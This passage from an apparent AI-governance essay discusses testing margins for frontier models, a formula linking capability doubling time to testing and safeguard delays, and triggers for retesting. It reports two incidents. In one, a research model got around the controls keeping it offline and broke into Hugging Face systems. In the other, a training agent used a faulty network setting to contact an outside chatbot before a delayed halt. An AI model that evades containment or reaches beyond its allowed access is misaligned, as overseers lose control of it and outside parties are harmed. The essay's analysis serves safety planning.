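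Outside evaluators face the same trade-off. According to Charnock and colleagues, the time they get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. With longer access they can write tests suited to the model, fix faults and repeat surprising results, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Four weeks of testing adds about one month to *T* + *S*, which raises the margin by a factor of 1.2 at the faster doubling time. That increase is small enough to accept if the extra time prevents even one serious elicitation failure.

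A developer can avoid part of the trade-off by running a small automatic test on every saved version of a model and a full assessment less often. The small test only has to detect that something has changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that evaluators work inside companies with access similar to employees', and says Anthropic has begun doing this. These evaluators could start on a new model without waiting for the company to arrange access.

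### Margins that bind at once

Some margins are so wide that current models already exceed the alarm level. Imagine that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks half the time. These are the alarm levels for three-month tests and three-month safeguards:

| Allowances | Margin | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Growth only, doubling every 7 months | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| Growth only, doubling every 3.5 months | 3.3 | 12 hours |
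| Faster growth and a jump of 2 | 6.6 | 6 hours |
| Faster growth, a jump of 2 and measurement error of 1.5 | 9.8 | 4 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, would have been below the first three alarms and above the last. A developer who finds itself in that position might be tempted to shrink the allowances until the alarm goes quiet, but the risk would be the same. It can instead rearrange the formula to see how much time is left. If *R* is the ratio of the danger level to current ability, then

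$$T+S \le D \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{J E}\right)$$

For Opus 4.5, *R* would have been about 7.5, which would have left 4.7 months at the faster doubling time. The developer would have had to fit testing and safeguards into those 4.7 months instead of six, for example by testing every six weeks. If *R* is smaller than *J* times *E*, no testing schedule is fast enough, and the developer has to treat the model as possibly already dangerous.

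It could also slow the growth. Companies did this several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A pause in releases keeps new abilities away from the public, but it does not by itself stop them from growing inside the company, where a thief or the model itself could misuse them.

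Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. In the formula, such limits act on *D*, the doubling time. Keeping it at seven months instead of three and a half would reduce the basic margin from 3.3 to 1.8 for every ability, including those nobody has thought to test. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would work similarly, but only for gains from pretraining.

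### Choosing a trigger when training methods change

DeepSeek moved quickly from V3 to R1 without new pretraining, which shows why the choice of trigger for retesting matters. Under a rule based on pretraining compute, R1 would not have needed a new test. With tests every three months, it could have gone untested for most of a quarter. A rule based on measured ability would have triggered a test as soon as somebody ran a broad set of benchmarks.

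Effective compute is supposed to capture such gains, but a developer can estimate how much a new method contributes only by measuring how much better the resulting models perform. This essentially makes effective compute a measure of ability. Anthropic's first two policies dealt with this by adding a time limit for post-training gains.

A trigger based on ability also ties the frequency of testing to the pace of progress. If a developer runs a full assessment after every 6-point rise in the ECI, it will test about once a year at the pace of non-reasoning models and every five months at the recent pace. The step cannot be much smaller, because Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about 3 points either side of the score. Ability triggers fail when a benchmark is saturated, or when the dangerous skill improves faster than the index.

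Calendar triggers are crude, but they do not depend on anyone noticing a change. On their own they can be too slow. Epoch lists seven Claude models released between 5 February and 24 July 2026, less than one six-month testing interval, and the best Claude score rose by 7.5 points in that time. A calendar works better as a backstop. It also prompts developers to retest old models with new elicitation techniques, which neither a compute trigger nor a release would do.

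Tests tied to release miss models a company never plans to release. In July 2026, a research model at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep it offline during an internal hacking test and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI had no plans to release it. The test itself created the danger, so containment had to be adequate before the evaluators knew what the model could do.

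OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would apply at the training stage that has produced much of the recent progress.

OpenAI has also shortened the time it takes to halt a model. On 20 September, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For dangers that a halt can contain, *S* is close to zero and frequent monitoring matters most. A halt can't contain the theft of a model's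 weights, so security against theft still needs a margin of months.

Anthropic's current policy includes a trigger based on the rate of AI progress. The company will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. That condition makes sense for a threshold about automated research, but it makes the trigger unsuitable for setting margins. If *D* falls from seven months to three and a half, the developer needs a wider margin whether the cause is automation, a new training method or more computers.

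For most developers, the most robust approach is to run a full assessment after a set rise in measured ability, a set rise in effective compute, a change in training method, or three months, whichever comes first. A change in method deserves its own trigger because it is the only one of these events that the developer knows about in advance. The developer can therefore widen the margin before the first large run with the new method, when it has no results for estimating *D* or *J*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment. A developer who takes that possibility seriously should give at least a rough numerical estimate of *J* so that others can challenge it.
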